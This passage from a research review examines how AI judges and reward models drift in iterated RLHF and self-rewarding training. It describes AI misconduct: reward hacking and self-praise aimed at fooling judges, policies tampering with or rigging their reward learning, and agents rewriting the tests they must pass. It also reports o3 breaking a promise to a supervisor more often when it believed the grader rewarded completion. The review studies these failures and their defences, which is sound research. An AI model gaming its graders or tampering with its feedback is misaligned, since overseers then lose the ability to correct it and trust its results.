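Wilson and colleagues tested the effect of label errors by changing labels on the same set of answers and comparing the resulting update with the one correct labels would give. They measured the alignment between the two updates, where 1 means they point in the same direction on average and 0 means they are unrelated. Reversing 20% of the labels at random left the alignment at about 1, but reversing the same share by a rule based on length lowered it to 0.29. The rule took the reward away from the longest correct answers and gave it to the shortest incorrect ones, so the errors pushed the model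 in similar directions. When the rule reversed 31% of the labels, the update pointed slightly away from the correct one. Majority-vote errors affected the update much as random errors did on all five models tested.

Training with majority-vote rewards can also correct some of a model's wrong majority answers. Before training, the model's majority answer was wrong on 66 of 134 hard test problems. After 20 updates with these rewards, it was correct on 13 of those 66, about three times as many as chance variation between samples would produce. The model had not trained on any of the test problems, so the improvement must have come from training on other problems.

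Training on correct labels still worked better. On MATH500, training on majority-vote labels raised the accuracy of single answers by 23.7 percentage points, nearly as much as the 26.2 points from correct labels. But it raised the accuracy of the majority answer by only 2.6 points, compared with 9.9 from correct labels. Majority-vote training mostly taught the model to reach on its first attempt the answer it would otherwise have reached by voting.

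Wilson and colleagues' runs were too short to show a collapse like the one on DAPO. But the errors in successive updates pointed in slightly similar directions, so they built up a little faster than unrelated errors would. This kind of shared tendency grows in Ding's model of many prompts, though nine updates are too few to tell whether it would have kept growing in these runs.

### Should the labels change with the policy?

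Shafayat and colleagues also tried fixing the labels before training by taking all the majority votes from the original model, so that only the policy changed. Training became much more stable and reached about the same accuracy as with updated labels, so updating them had added instability without a clear benefit.

Wilson and colleagues found the opposite, an advantage for votes from the current model. The original model's votes were nearly as accurate, but training on them gave much less of the update that correct labels would have produced.

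The two results may describe different stages of training. Wilson and colleagues compared individual updates in short runs, while Shafayat and colleagues followed test accuracy for much longer. Current votes could be more useful early on and more dangerous later, once the policy has learned to produce matching answers. The studies also used different models and problems, and neither tested updating the votes at first and then freezing them.

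### Collapse with a fixed grader

A model can collapse during self-improvement even when the judge isn't at fault. In *Self-Improvement Can Self-Regress*, Lin (2026) trained models on programming problems, using a fixed grader that ran each program to determine the reward. The models learned from their own attempts but never judged them, so only the policy changed.

In one 200-step run with a 7-billion-parameter model, the success rate rose from 25% to 81% within about 50 steps, then fell almost to zero by the end. Lin then trained models in ten consecutive stages of 20 steps. On average, the success rate at the end of a stage was about 17 percentage points below its peak, both with a simple reinforcement learning method and with GRPO, a common method that compares each answer's reward with its group's average.

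A KL penalty did not prevent the falls. Over three stages of 50 steps each, models trained with a penalty never finished a stage above 10%, while a model trained without one finished the three stages at 6%, 75% and 22%. Lin suggests that the penalty kept the model in each stage close to the damaged model left by the previous stage.

The size of the collapse is uncertain because these measurements are noisy. The highest of 20 noisy scores will usually exceed the last one even if the model hasn't changed. When Lin trained the model from its peak and a collapsed version for another 20 steps, they finished at 81% and 0%, but their success rates over those steps averaged 27% and 24%. Models trained for five stages scored 12% in one evaluation and 42% in another, although a larger untrained model scored about the same in both.

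In the 200-step run, Lin's grader gave failing programs no reward, so the reward fell along with the model's ability. In Shafayat and colleagues' experiment with majority voting, the reward was near its maximum while accuracy collapsed. Developers watching only the training reward would have noticed the first failure but mistaken the second for success.

Stopping each stage soon after the previous stage's peak and continuing from the best version gave a final success rate of 22%, compared with 12% without early stopping. There were only three runs with early stopping and five without, and their margins of error overlapped. When Lin combined early stopping with GRPO, one of three runs still fell to zero in its last stage.

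### Does training on its own outputs strengthen a model's traits?

Self-training might also exaggerate a model's habits. A slightly flattering model could learn from its own flattering answers and become more flattering in every round. Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) tested this with seven traits, including sycophancy, superstitious optimism and contempt for people, in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*. An idempotent operation has no further effect when repeated.

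Researchers first trained a model to show a trait, then trained each new model on the previous model's outputs. No judge took part in the training, and a separate model, GPT-4o-mini, scored the trait's strength from 1 to 100 only for measurement. A run counted as amplification if, in the fourth cycle or later, the score was at least 15 points higher than that of the first trait-trained model.

When new models simply imitated their predecessor's text, the trait usually stayed the same or faded. Only 12 of 270 trials with free-form documents showed amplification. With chat answers, amplification depended on small details. Superstitious optimism grew in some runs that began with 24 training examples but almost disappeared with 26. Ten repetitions of one such run, starting from the same trait-trained model with different random seeds, produced no amplification. Sycophancy grew in five of ten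 repetitions.

Amplification usually also made the answers worse. The model with the strongest superstitious optimism ended up writing mostly strings of lucky emojis. This limits the danger of accidental runaway amplification, since people would quickly notice such a model.

Unlike imitation, DPO reliably strengthened traits, sometimes to the maximum. In each cycle, Roe and colleagues continued training the latest model, always treating its answer as the winner and the initial model's answer as the loser. These comparisons kept pushing the model further from where it had started, whereas imitation copies a trait imperfectly. The answers mostly remained coherent, although sentences became much shorter in some runs.

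When the researchers restarted from the initial model in every cycle, the amplification almost always disappeared. The one exception used a constant learning rate and a large dataset, and there the trait stopped growing after the second cycle. Wolf and colleagues also found that restarting was safest in iterated RLHF, where a retrained reward model supplied the scores. Self-rewarding methods usually continue from the latest model, as did the version of DPO that amplified traits.

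A real judge would not always prefer the newest model, so this experiment is closer to a worst case than to ordinary self-rewarding. It matches the case where a judge consistently favors a trait the policy already has. The models and datasets were also small, and the researchers measured each trait with only 12 questions.

### What separates gains from collapse?

The model's starting ability seems to matter most. He and colleagues found that performance rose and then fell with all rewards based on a model's own votes or confidence. How soon it fell depended mainly on whether the model's initial confidence matched correctness, and much less on the details of the method. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026), only a small model specialized in mathematics remained stable in long training with majority-vote rewards. Even that model collapsed after about 200 steps when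 its own confidence was the reward.

Easier problems help for the same reason. Shafayat and colleagues avoided collapse on DAPO for three full passes by training on only the easiest third of the problems. They could choose these without an answer key by taking the ones on which the model's votes agreed most often. But the reward quickly rose to about 0.9, which left the model little to learn from, so the easier problems may have only delayed the collapse.

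Training on a very small dataset can avoid collapse even when the problems are hard. On a set of 30 competition problems, the model soon gave a consistent answer to each one, which left almost nothing to reward, so further training had little effect. He and colleagues report that small datasets prevented collapse even when all the initial majority answers were wrong. With a large dataset, the model keeps encountering problems that it answers inconsistently, and giving the same answer to every problem may be easier to learn than solving them.

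The length of training also matters, because many of these runs improved before they collapsed. On DAPO, Shafayat and colleagues could find a good stopping point by holding back 1% of the problems, about 170, and checking the model's answers to them against the answer key. Accuracy on several other tests peaked at nearly the same step, so stopping there kept most of the gains. They could not have used the model's own reward to decide when to stop, because it kept rising after accuracy began to fall.

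## Can the model in training influence what its judge learns?

A policy can exploit a frozen judge's mistakes, but it cannot change the judge. Once the judge is trained on the policy's answers, those answers also affect how it scores later ones. In the self-judging experiments, persuasive wrong answers earned high scores by exploiting mistakes the judge already made. If training on such answers also makes the next judge favor persuasive answers, the policy has influenced what the judge learns.

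Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, use the term "feedback tampering" for an agent's influence over how its reward function is trained or updated. They say an agent has an instrumental goal to cause an event if it can do so and doing so would increase its reward. Influencing the judge can meet both conditions, depending on how the judge learns.

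### A child asking for career advice

*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) studies an agent that learns its reward function while trying to maximize it. The paper defines a reward-learning process $\rho$ as a rule that gives each possible reward function $R$ a probability $P(R\,|\,h,\rho)$, based on the complete history $h$ of what the agent has done and observed. In RLHF, $\rho$ would be the procedure that turns comparisons into a reward model.

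In one example, a child asks one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor. The parent's answer determines which reward function the child will use. Banking is easier, so the child can earn 10 under the banker reward, $R_B$, but only 1 under the doctor reward, $R_D$. Whether asking counts as learning depends on what the child already believes about the parents.

| Child's belief before asking | Chance of "banker" from the mother | Chance of "banker" from the father | Learning process |
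|---|---|---|---|
| The parents agree, but either answer is equally likely | 50% | 50% | Uninfluenceable |
| Each parent is equally likely to give either answer, independently | 50% | 50% | Unriggable but influenceable |
| The mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor" | 100% | 0% | Riggable |

A learning process is unriggable if the agent cannot shift the expected outcome of learning. Formally, the average reward function

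$$\sum_h P(h\,|\,\pi)\sum_R P(R\,|\,h,\rho)\,R$$

must be the same for every policy $\pi$, and this must remain true whatever has happened so far. In the table's last row, the child can choose the outcome by choosing whom to ask, so the process is riggable.

Being uninfluenceable is a stronger condition. Facts about the environment must determine the reward function, so that the agent's actions can only uncover those facts:

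$$P(R\,|\,h,\rho)=\sum_\mu P(R\,|\,\mu)\,P(\mu\,|\,h),$$

where $\mu$ is a possible environment. When the parents always agree, asking either one reveals the same fact. When their answers are independent, they will sometimes disagree, and then the career depends on whom the child asks. The child can't predict which choice leads to banking, so the average stays the same, but no fact about the world settles which career is right.

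Even an unriggable process can fail badly. Suppose a coin flip decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and the agent earns a reward if its side wins. Before the flip, the agent can swap the two reward functions but not the pieces, so that it is rewarded when its opponent wins. The process is unriggable because the chance of a reward for a white win is 50% with or without the swap. But after a swap, the agent earns its reward by losing, which is much easier than winning.

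Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable. Armstrong and colleagues also prove a partial converse: given a large enough set of possible environments, every unriggable process has an uninfluenceable counterpart with the same expected reward function after every history. The counterpart can be strange. For the independent parents, it assigns $1.5R_B-0.5R_D$ to the world where both say "banker" and an even mixture of $R_B$ and $R_D$ to worlds where they disagree. If the mother says "banker", the rewards for these two possibilities average to $R_B$. Because the averages match, the best behavior is the same under both processes, and the chess agent would still swap its rewards. An uninfluenceable process therefore doesn't ensure that the agent learns the right standard.

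### Choosing what every standard rates as worse

A riggable process can lead an agent to accept a loss under every reward function it might learn. Suppose the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", and that asking the mother means losing 1 point.

| Choice | Value under the banker reward | Value under the doctor reward |
|---|---|---|
| Ask the mother | **9** | 0 |
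| Ask the father | 10 | **1** |

Asking the father scores one point higher under either reward. But the child will use the banker reward after asking the mother and the doctor reward after asking the father, so the child compares the two values in bold and asks the mother, getting 9 instead of 1.

Armstrong and colleagues call this sacrificing reward with certainty. They prove that the best policy for an unriggable process never does it, and that for any riggable process, some relabeling of the possible reward functions would make the best policy do it. A riggable process might not cause such a loss as it stands, but nothing in its structure prevents one.

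### A standard the agent cannot move

If an agent must maximize whatever reward function someone will write in an envelope an hour from now, it can gain by writing one itself. The proposed fix is to have it maximize a counterfactual reward function instead, the one that the person would have written if nobody had turned the agent on. Writing its own then no longer helps, because that can't change what would have happened without the agent.

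More generally, designers choose a default policy in advance. The agent uses the reward function that the learning process would have produced if the agent had followed that policy. Its real actions can still help it discover this reward function, but they cannot change it.

Armstrong and colleagues tested the repair on a small grid. Money was one square north of the agent, a stethoscope one square south, the father one square west and the mother two squares east. Each turn reduced the reward by 0.1. The default policy was to go to the mother, so the repaired process treated her answer as correct. The table gives each agent's reward as measured by the mother's answer.

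| Parents' answers | Ordinary agent | Agent with the repair |
|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor", known in advance | 9.5: visits the mother, then takes the money | 9.9: takes the money at once |
| Both "doctor", known in advance | −0.1: takes the money without asking | 0.9: takes the stethoscope |
| All four combinations equally likely | 2.45: asks the father, who is closer | 5.0: asks the mother |

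The ordinary agent made different mistakes in each case. When it knew the mother would say "banker", it still had to go and ask before the banker reward applied. When it knew both parents would say "doctor", it avoided asking, because until it asked, the learning process gave each career a 50% chance, which made taking the money worth 4.9 by its own calculation. The process in the last row is unriggable, yet the agent took the wrong object whenever the parents disagreed.

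These results illustrate the theory but give little evidence of how often such failures occur in practice. Also, the mother's answer was correct only because the researchers chose it as the standard. If the default policy had consulted someone who gave bad advice, the repair would have protected that advice from change.

### What the repair would mean for RLHF

The most literal version of this repair in RLHF would use the original fine-tuned model as the default policy and train the judge only on comparisons of that model's answers. The policy in training could not affect those comparisons. But this is a frozen judge, with the same staleness that retraining is meant to fix. Training the judge on comparisons of the latest policy's answers keeps it current, but those answers also give the policy a way to influence it.

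Armstrong and colleagues recognize this conflict. They expect almost any learning process that people can modify while it runs to be riggable, and they suggest looking for compromises that are "almost unriggable".

A policy's influence over which answers people compare isn't necessarily harmful. Suppose an ideal learner thinks there is a 50% chance that people prefer brief answers. One comparison might move this estimate to 80% or 20% with equal probability, while a less informative one might move it to 60% or 40%. The average is 50% in both cases, so a policy could change how fast this learner learns by supplying different answers, but could not push it in a chosen direction. Selecting informative pairs, as Asghari and colleagues did, is therefore not rigging in itself.

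Real reward models don't meet this ideal, because they can learn misleading patterns and labelers' mistakes. Changing the policy can then change the judge in predictable ways.

### Does training reward planned influence?

Armstrong and colleagues' agent plans over the whole learning process and counts the reward it will receive under whatever reward function it ends up with. An ordinary RLHF update only raises the policy's score under the current reward model, which it treats as fixed even if developers will retrain it the following week.

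Suppose a style of answer loses 0.5 points under the current judge but would lead the next judge to score the policy 2 points higher. An agent that planned across both rounds would adopt the style for a net gain of 1.5 points. The ordinary update is based only on the current judge's score, so it makes the style less common.

Everitt and colleagues discuss a similar safeguard for agents that do plan, called current-reward-function optimization. The agent evaluates future outcomes with its current reward function, so it gains nothing from making its future reward function easier to satisfy. But if it expects a new reward function to change its behavior, it may have a reason to prevent the update, which they also count as tampering.

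Short-sighted updates may not be enough if something else selects for long-term results. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) distinguish between present and revealed incentives. An incentive is present if a behavior would improve performance, and it is revealed to the learner if the learner would adopt that behavior given enough ability and experience. An incentive that is present but not revealed is hidden, and a change to the training method may reveal it.

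In one of their tests, a learner predicted two random numbers that each averaged zero. Predicting zero for both gave the lowest expected error at each step, but predicting above 0.5 for one number made the other easier to predict at the next step. This added at least 0.25 to the expected squared error immediately but could reduce later error by more. Learners given ordinary training did not exploit this effect. The researchers then added population-based training, which repeatedly replaces the worst fifth of a group of learners with copies of the best. This could produce learners that exploited the effect, although the measure of performance had not changed.

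In another test, Q-learning, a standard reinforcement learning method, sometimes pursued future gains even though the researchers had set it to value only the immediate reward. So a short-sighted objective is good evidence against planned influence but doesn't rule it out.

Developers could create a similar selection effect in iterated RLHF if they ran several policies for many rounds, each with a judge trained on that policy's answers, and kept the policy with the highest score from its own judge. This would favor policies whose answers had led their judges to give higher scores for the same quality, even though no single update rewarded that change. Scoring all the policies with one separate, fixed evaluator would remove that advantage.

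Krueger and colleagues' remedy was to rotate learners among copies of the environment, so that no learner benefited from changes it had made. This worked in the simple tests but not in their simulation of a news recommender.

### Influence without a plan

A policy can also change its judge by accident, because it supplies the answers that people compare, and a comparison doesn't record why one answer won. Suppose a policy praises the user's question in 80% of its correct answers and 20% of its wrong ones. Labelers ignore the praise and always choose the correct answer over the wrong one. Only the correct answer contains praise in 64% of these pairs, and only the wrong answer does in 4%. So when just one of the two answers contains praise, that answer wins 16 times out of 17.

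A Bradley-Terry reward model that could detect praise but not correctness would learn to add $\ln 16$, or about 2.8 points, for praise. One that recognized correctness perfectly would learn to add nothing for it. Real reward models are somewhere in between, so they can give some of the credit for good answers to a habit that accompanies them. The next policy is then rewarded for praising every question, without any labeler having wanted this or any policy having planned it.

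*Alignment Tampering* shows that RLHF can strengthen unwanted habits in this way even if the model doesn't know it is being trained, but the paper doesn't establish whether this happens naturally.

Developers can reduce this kind of influence by adding pairs of answers that differ only in the suspect habit. For example, if two answers are equally correct but only one includes praise, and labelers choose each about equally often, their choices are evidence that the reward model should not reward praise. This works only for habits that developers have thought to test. Using answers from several models also helps, unless the models share the habit.

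The labelers may change too. Krueger and colleagues point to evidence that seeing a false news story makes people more likely to believe it, and warn that a system trained on human feedback could improve its results by making people's preferences easier to satisfy. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) formalizes this problem using reward functions that can change as people interact with an AI system. It compares eight definitions of alignment in this setting and finds that each either may fail to prevent undesirable influence or is too cautious to be practical.

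Accidental influence isn't directed toward any particular outcome, so it may make the judge stricter as easily as more lenient. But it can persist if each judge rewards a habit and each policy produces more examples of it, because retraining may then settle at a stable point that includes the habit.

### Do models act on what they think a grader rewards?

Planned influence would be more plausible in a model that keeps track of its judge. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, July 2026), a study by Apollo Research and OpenAI, tested how much a model's behavior depends on what it believes its grader rewards. The study used versions of OpenAI's o3 saved during reinforcement learning for capabilities, before any safety training.

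The researchers trained two copies of each version on invented documents. One copy's documents said the grader rewarded completing tasks while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. The other copy's documents reversed the two preferences. The researchers then gave each copy a programming task it could complete only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader supposedly rewarded completion | Broke the promise when the grader supposedly rewarded honesty |
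|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. In a separate test of harmless choices, such as single or double quotation marks, the model also became more likely to follow the grader's preferences over those of users or leadership, on average across 14 programming evaluations. The balance between users and leadership changed much less, so the model had not simply become more responsive to everyone's preferences.

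This increase was in behavior, while the share of answers in which the model explicitly reasoned about satisfying a grader stayed roughly flat, at 30% to 32%, on tests designed to bring out such reasoning. In a March 2026 post, *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, OpenAI had reported that a broader kind of reasoning, about how a task might be rewarded, graded or monitored, rose during o3's capabilities training. The rise occurred even on tasks where total reasoning stayed about the same.

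Højmark and colleagues studied a single training run that used mostly short programming tasks. The documents described a grader with fixed preferences, and no judge learned from the model's answers. The experiment therefore doesn't show that a model would give up reward now to shape a later judge. A model could do that deliberately only if it understood that its answers affect the next judge and cared about what happens after the current task.

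The finding raises a more immediate concern about updated judges. Højmark and colleagues warn that training such a model may change only its beliefs about what the grader rewards. Retraining the judge to value honesty could then make the model honest where it expects that judge to score it, without changing its behavior elsewhere.

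## Can checkable answers and outside audits keep an updated judge accurate?

A judge that learns from its own verdicts can drift with nothing to correct it. An answer key can correct it because the policy cannot change the key by writing more persuasively. Answer keys exist for much of mathematics and programming, but not for most of what people want from a language model. For tasks without one, developers have to rely on the judge's skill carrying over from checkable tasks, or pay people to audit the judge.

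### Teaching a flexible judge with a strict program

One reason to use a learned judge even when a program can check answers is that such programs can reject correct ones. In *Cooper*, Hong, Yan and colleagues (2025) tested Math-Verify, a program that finds the final answer in a math solution and compares it with the correct one. Of the solutions it accepted, 96% were correct, but it accepted only 63% of the correct solutions because it often failed to read answers in unexpected formats. A 4-billion-parameter language model accepted 99% of the correct solutions, but about 10% of the solutions it accepted were wrong.

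Cooper uses the program to train a judge and the judge to score the policy. The judge is a 1.5-billion-parameter reward model that reads the problem, the correct answer and the policy's solution. It first learned from 58,700 solutions that Math-Verify and the language model had labeled the same way. Each step of reinforcement learning then has five parts:

1. The policy writes 16 solutions to each problem.
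2. The reward model scores them, and the policy learns from the scores.
3. Math-Verify checks the same solutions, and Cooper picks one at random from those it accepts.
4. An assistant model rewrites that solution so that it ends in a wrong answer. If Math-Verify accepts the rewritten version, the assistant tries again.
5. The reward model trains on the pair with the usual Bradley-Terry loss, so that it scores the original higher.

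If Cooper can't build a valid pair for a problem, the reward model skips that problem. The assistant was a copy of the policy's starting model, so it added no knowledge from a stronger system. The check on rewritten solutions is weaker than the check on correct ones, because 28% of the solutions that Math-Verify rejected in the earlier test were correct. This probably matters little, since the assistant was trying to write a wrong answer.

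Hong and colleagues trained two small policies on 10,000 problems and measured their average accuracy on five math tests.

| Source of the reward | Qwen2.5, 1.5B | Llama 3.2, 1B |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 54.6% | 38.5% |
| Frozen reward model | 29.2% | 24.8% |
| Math-Verify alone | 57.5% | 42.2% |
| Cooper | 58.0% | 42.7% |

(The paper prints Qwen averages of 54.9% before training and 38.9% with the frozen reward model. Neither matches its own test scores, so the table gives the averages of those scores.)

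With the frozen reward model, Qwen's accuracy collapsed after about 120 steps while its reward jumped to nearly the maximum. With Cooper, the average reward stayed around 0.5 and accuracy kept rising.

The frozen judge failed even though it was given the correct answer every time and scored 89.4% on a benchmark of math solutions. The updated judge stayed at about 89.7% throughout training. The updates barely changed the judge's accuracy on ordinary solutions, but they prevented the mistakes that the policy would otherwise have exploited.

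How they did so is less clear. All the wrong solutions in Cooper's pairs come from the assistant, so the judge never trains on a policy's answer that fooled it. Hong and colleagues think regular updates close loopholes before the policy can exploit them. The pairs, which can be very similar except for the final answer, may instead have taught the judge to give more weight to that answer. In that case, a judge trained on such pairs in advance and then frozen might have survived too. The experiments don't separate these explanations.

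Cooper also beat Math-Verify alone by only half a point on each model. Where a program can check most answers, a learned judge adds little, however well developers maintain it. The method looks more useful for tasks where a rule can reliably recognize some good answers but misses many others.

### Scoring each step with labels for final answers

A process reward model scores each step of a solution, but labels for steps are expensive. *Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) introduced PRIME, which updates such a model during training using only labels for final answers.

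PRIME uses the reward that DPO implies, with a second language model, $\pi_\phi$, as the reward model. The probability of an answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so the logarithm splits into a sum:

$$r(y) = \beta \log\frac{\pi_\phi(y|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)} = \sum_t \beta \log\frac{\pi_\phi(y_t|x,y_{<t})}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_t|x,y_{<t})}.$$

Here $y_t$ is the token at position $t$ and $y_{<t}$ is everything before it. Training adjusts $\pi_\phi$ so that $\sigma(r(y))$ predicts whether the whole answer is correct. Each term in the sum then serves as the reward for one token. The experiments set $\beta$ to 0.05, so a token three times as likely under the reward model as under the reference gets a reward of 0.05 × ln 3, or about 0.055. If the token rewards add up to 1, the model predicts a 73% chance that the answer is correct.

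In each step of PRIME, the policy answers 256 prompts four times each. A program compares math answers with the answer key and runs tests on code. PRIME drops prompts that are too easy or too hard, updates the reward model on the remaining answers, and trains the policy on the token rewards combined with the program's results.

After 240 steps of training with PRIME, a 7-billion-parameter policy's average score on seven math and programming tests rose from 28.8% to 41.0%. It reached 36.9% when the policy trained on the program's correctness checks alone. PRIME also needed 40% as many steps to reach the same training reward.

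Cui and colleagues also compared frozen and updated reward models. They trained one in advance on 500,000 additional examples from other models. When they froze it, it was accurate at first but got steadily worse at telling the policy's correct answers from its wrong ones. When they kept updating it, its accuracy rose, and the policy did better too. A reward model that began as a copy of the starting policy, with no prior training as a judge, worked best. It initially gave every token a reward of zero, and its training as a judge came entirely from checks on the current policy's answers.

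The same staleness appeared in iterated RLHF, but here fresh labels take almost no effort to produce. The policy also never depended on the learned judge alone, because its reward always included the result of the program's check.

SAVE rescores the policy's answers after each update to the reward model, while PRIME normally uses the scores from before the update. When Cui and colleagues tried rescoring with PRIME, the reward model became more accurate on those answers, but the policy's training reward hardly changed. The reward model may have been more accurate partly because it had just been trained on the correct labels for the same answers.

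Labels for final answers can also be misleading. Wang, Tian and colleagues point out that a checker that looks only at the result gives the same reward to a valid derivation and to a lucky guess with invented reasoning. They also describe programming agents that rewrite the tests they are supposed to pass. A judge trained on these results would learn to reward both lucky guesses and altered tests. An answer key therefore provides an outside check only on what it covers, and a test provides one only if the policy can't edit it.

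### Does skill at judging carry over to open-ended tasks?

Moonshot, a Chinese AI company, built a large model's training around the idea that checkable answers can help keep an updated judge accurate. According to the *Kimi K2 Technical Report* (2025), the model acted as its own judge, or "critic", on open-ended prompts such as requests for creative writing. The critic first learned to judge from a mixture of public and internal preference data. During reinforcement learning, it compared pairs of answers using written criteria. Meanwhile, the policy was working on tasks with checkable answers, and Moonshot used the results to keep updating the critic. The report describes this as transfer learning that grounds the critic's subjective judgments in verifiable data.

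The written criteria did not come from this process. Some described general qualities, such as clarity and a natural conversational style, and others banned tricks such as opening with a compliment to the user or explaining why the answer is a good one. The report acknowledges that the criteria may favor answers that sound confident even when the question is ambiguous, partly because they penalize phrases such as "I might be wrong". Checkable tasks are unlikely to correct this preference, because a math problem has one right answer and a critic trained on math has little chance to learn when a confident answer is inappropriate.

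In July 2025, the finished model ranked fifth overall and first among open models on a public leaderboard based on blind votes, with more than 3,000 votes. But that ranking reflects everything Moonshot did, from the training data to the written criteria, so it is weak evidence of what the critic's updates contributed. A direct test would update one copy of the critic on checkable tasks, leave another copy unchanged, and compare both with people's judgments of open-ended answers. The *Kimi K2 Technical Report* presents the transfer as a reason for the design but does not isolate its effect this way.

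Research on reasoning steps tests a smaller jump, from judging final answers to judging the steps that lead to them. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains a judge to label each step and then say whether the whole solution is correct, but rewards it only for the final verdict. The paper argues that the step labels still improve when the judge has to follow the steps to get that verdict right. By the same reasoning, a judge that can predict the outcome from a superficial clue does not need to learn to judge the steps.

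*Stepwise Think-Critique* (2025) trained a single model to solve problems and criticize its own steps. Rewarding the critiques raised the share of faulty steps the model caught from 31.6% to 57.3%, according to GPT-5-mini's labels of which steps were faulty. But using the step critiques as an additional reward for solving problems did not produce robust gains.

Whether judging skill carries over to open-ended tasks probably depends on the same condition. Math problems can teach a model to check arithmetic and notice contradictions, which are both part of judging a business plan, but they offer no evidence about what an audience finds funny. Even among checkable tasks, judging ability varies widely. In Song and colleagues' experiments, a model's own verdicts helped it a great deal on sudoku and hardly at all on factual questions. The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*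 (2026) makes the related point that when evaluators are built on medical records and written standards, those human sources still determine what the evaluators learn to reward.

### Adding a program's verdict to the reward

Developers can also leave the judge unchanged and add the outside check directly to the policy's reward. Alibaba's Qwen team did this in *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), which trains language models to simulate computer environments. For example, the model is given a terminal command and has to predict what the terminal will display.

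A language model judge scores each prediction from 1 to 5 on five qualities, including factual accuracy and consistency. The average, multiplied by 5, gives a reward between 5 and 25. Some tasks also come with a program that checks the prediction and returns 0 or 25. The team combined the judge's score and the program's in a ratio of 9 to 1.

During training, the policy learned to praise its own predictions by adding statements that an operation had succeeded and that every field was correct. It also repeated key terms from the judge's instructions. The team credits the program's verdict, which praise cannot affect, with limiting this behavior. They also told the judge to require an exact match wherever the correct output was fully determined and removed the policy's reasoning before the judge saw the answer.

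The program's share of the reward seems too small to have done this alone. If the 9-to-1 ratio weights the two scores for a single prediction, a prediction that fails the check loses 2.5 points out of 25. Self-praise that raised the judge's average rating by 0.6 on the five-point scale would more than offset that loss. Requiring exact matches probably helped more on the content it covered, because it completely removed the reward for praise there.

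The team tried two other rewards. For the first, a judge chose whether the new model's prediction or the original model's was closer to the real output. Training was slow because the judge's choices became unstable when both predictions were plausible. For the second, the judge decided whether a prediction could have come from a real environment, and training barely improved the model. A perfect prediction is indistinguishable from the real output, so the judge can only guess which is which.

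The team mentions no updates to the judge in its account of the reward, whereas Moonshot's critic changed throughout training. Two major Chinese developers are too few to show which practice is more common, but their accounts show that large-scale training can use either. Both teams found it necessary to block self-praise with explicit rules.

### Letting the policy's failures show where the judge is wrong

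When no program can check an answer, the outside evidence has to come from people. *Scaling Verification for Self-Improvement in Embodied Reasoning* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026) describes VeriFine, a method meant to use people's time efficiently. It trains models that drive a car or steer a robot and explain their decisions. The main experiment used an 8-billion-parameter driving model that takes in camera images, generates written reasoning and plans a path.

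The judge answers five yes-or-no questions about each output. Two ask whether the action follows the driving instruction and whether it is safe. The other three ask whether the reasoning describes what is visible, covers everything relevant, and correctly explains the action. The action counts for 60% of the score and the reasoning for 40%. An action that contradicts the instruction gets none of the 60%, and one that follows it but is unsafe gets half. An unsafe action with flawless reasoning can therefore still score 0.7 out of 1.

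Claude Opus 5, a large model, applied these criteria well but took about 21 seconds per output, far too slow for reinforcement learning. The researchers therefore trained a 2-billion-parameter model to imitate its judgments, which took 0.07 seconds per output, and used this smaller judge to supply the rewards.

VeriFine keeps the judge fixed while the policy trains. Every 150 steps, a separate evaluator scores the policy on a fixed set of driving scenarios, comparing its reasoning with reference explanations that experts have checked. If progress stalls, or if the judge's rewards and the evaluator's scores move apart, the judge gets a revision:

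1. An AI agent collects outputs from the latest policy, focusing on those where the judge seems uncertain or inconsistent.
2. Human experts score them.
3. The agent rewrites the details of the judge's criteria and tests each new version against the human scores.
4. When this stops helping, the experts review the remaining disagreements. They can correct the judge, clarify the criteria or change their own scores.
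5. The agent keeps a revision only if it improves agreement on the new cases without much loss on the old ones.

The first version of the small judge had a correlation of 0.72 with human scores on mostly ordinary driving scenarios. (A correlation of 1 means that two sets of scores rise and fall together perfectly, and 0 means they are unrelated.) Its correlation was 0.07 on harder cases collected from the improved policy, such as pedestrians entering the lane. After revision, it reached 0.74 on those cases. A third round of work on the known errors raised the correlation over all test cases from 0.71 to 0.82.

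The policies' results show how much the better judge mattered. Zhou, Luo and colleagues trained every policy from the same starting model, with the same number of examples and steps. The table gives the fixed evaluator's average score out of 100. The starting model scored 60.6.

| Judge supplying the reward | Randomly chosen training scenarios | Scenarios chosen with the judge's help |
|---|---|---|
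| First version | 58.7 | 67.3 |
| Second version | 65.3 | 70.6 |
| Third version | 68.5 | 71.6 |

The middle column is more informative because only the judge changed from row to row. With random scenarios, training against the first judge made the policy slightly worse than no training, while training against the third improved it by eight points. This is some of the best evidence that correcting a judge improves the policy trained with it.

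The scores call for some caution because the fixed evaluator may share some of the judge's preferences. It learned from about 500,000 examples that AI models had scored with the same kind of criteria. A more independent measure, the average distance between the planned path and the one a human driver took, improved by only 1%, from 2.14 to 2.12 meters. The reward did not target that distance, and several paths can be equally safe, so the reasoning may still have improved.

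### How much human work did VeriFine need?

Zhou, Luo and colleagues describe the human guidance as small. Correcting the driving judge did take few cases, but evaluation took about nine times as many.

| Human-checked driving scenarios | Number | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Judge calibration | 612 | Revising the criteria |
| Judge testing | 732 | Measuring agreement with people |
| Policy monitoring | 2,134 | Deciding when to revise the judge |
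| Policy testing | 2,772 | Comparing the finished policies |

The total of 6,250 scenarios excludes the human driving data that the whole project relies on. The robot version used a smaller set, with 212 scenarios to calibrate the judge and 281 to test it.

The separate judge test set was worthwhile because experts could change their scores during calibration after reading the agent's explanation, which could raise agreement by moving them toward the judge. A different group scored the test cases without seeing the judge's scores, and the researchers then froze those labels. The final correlation of 0.82 comes from these cases.

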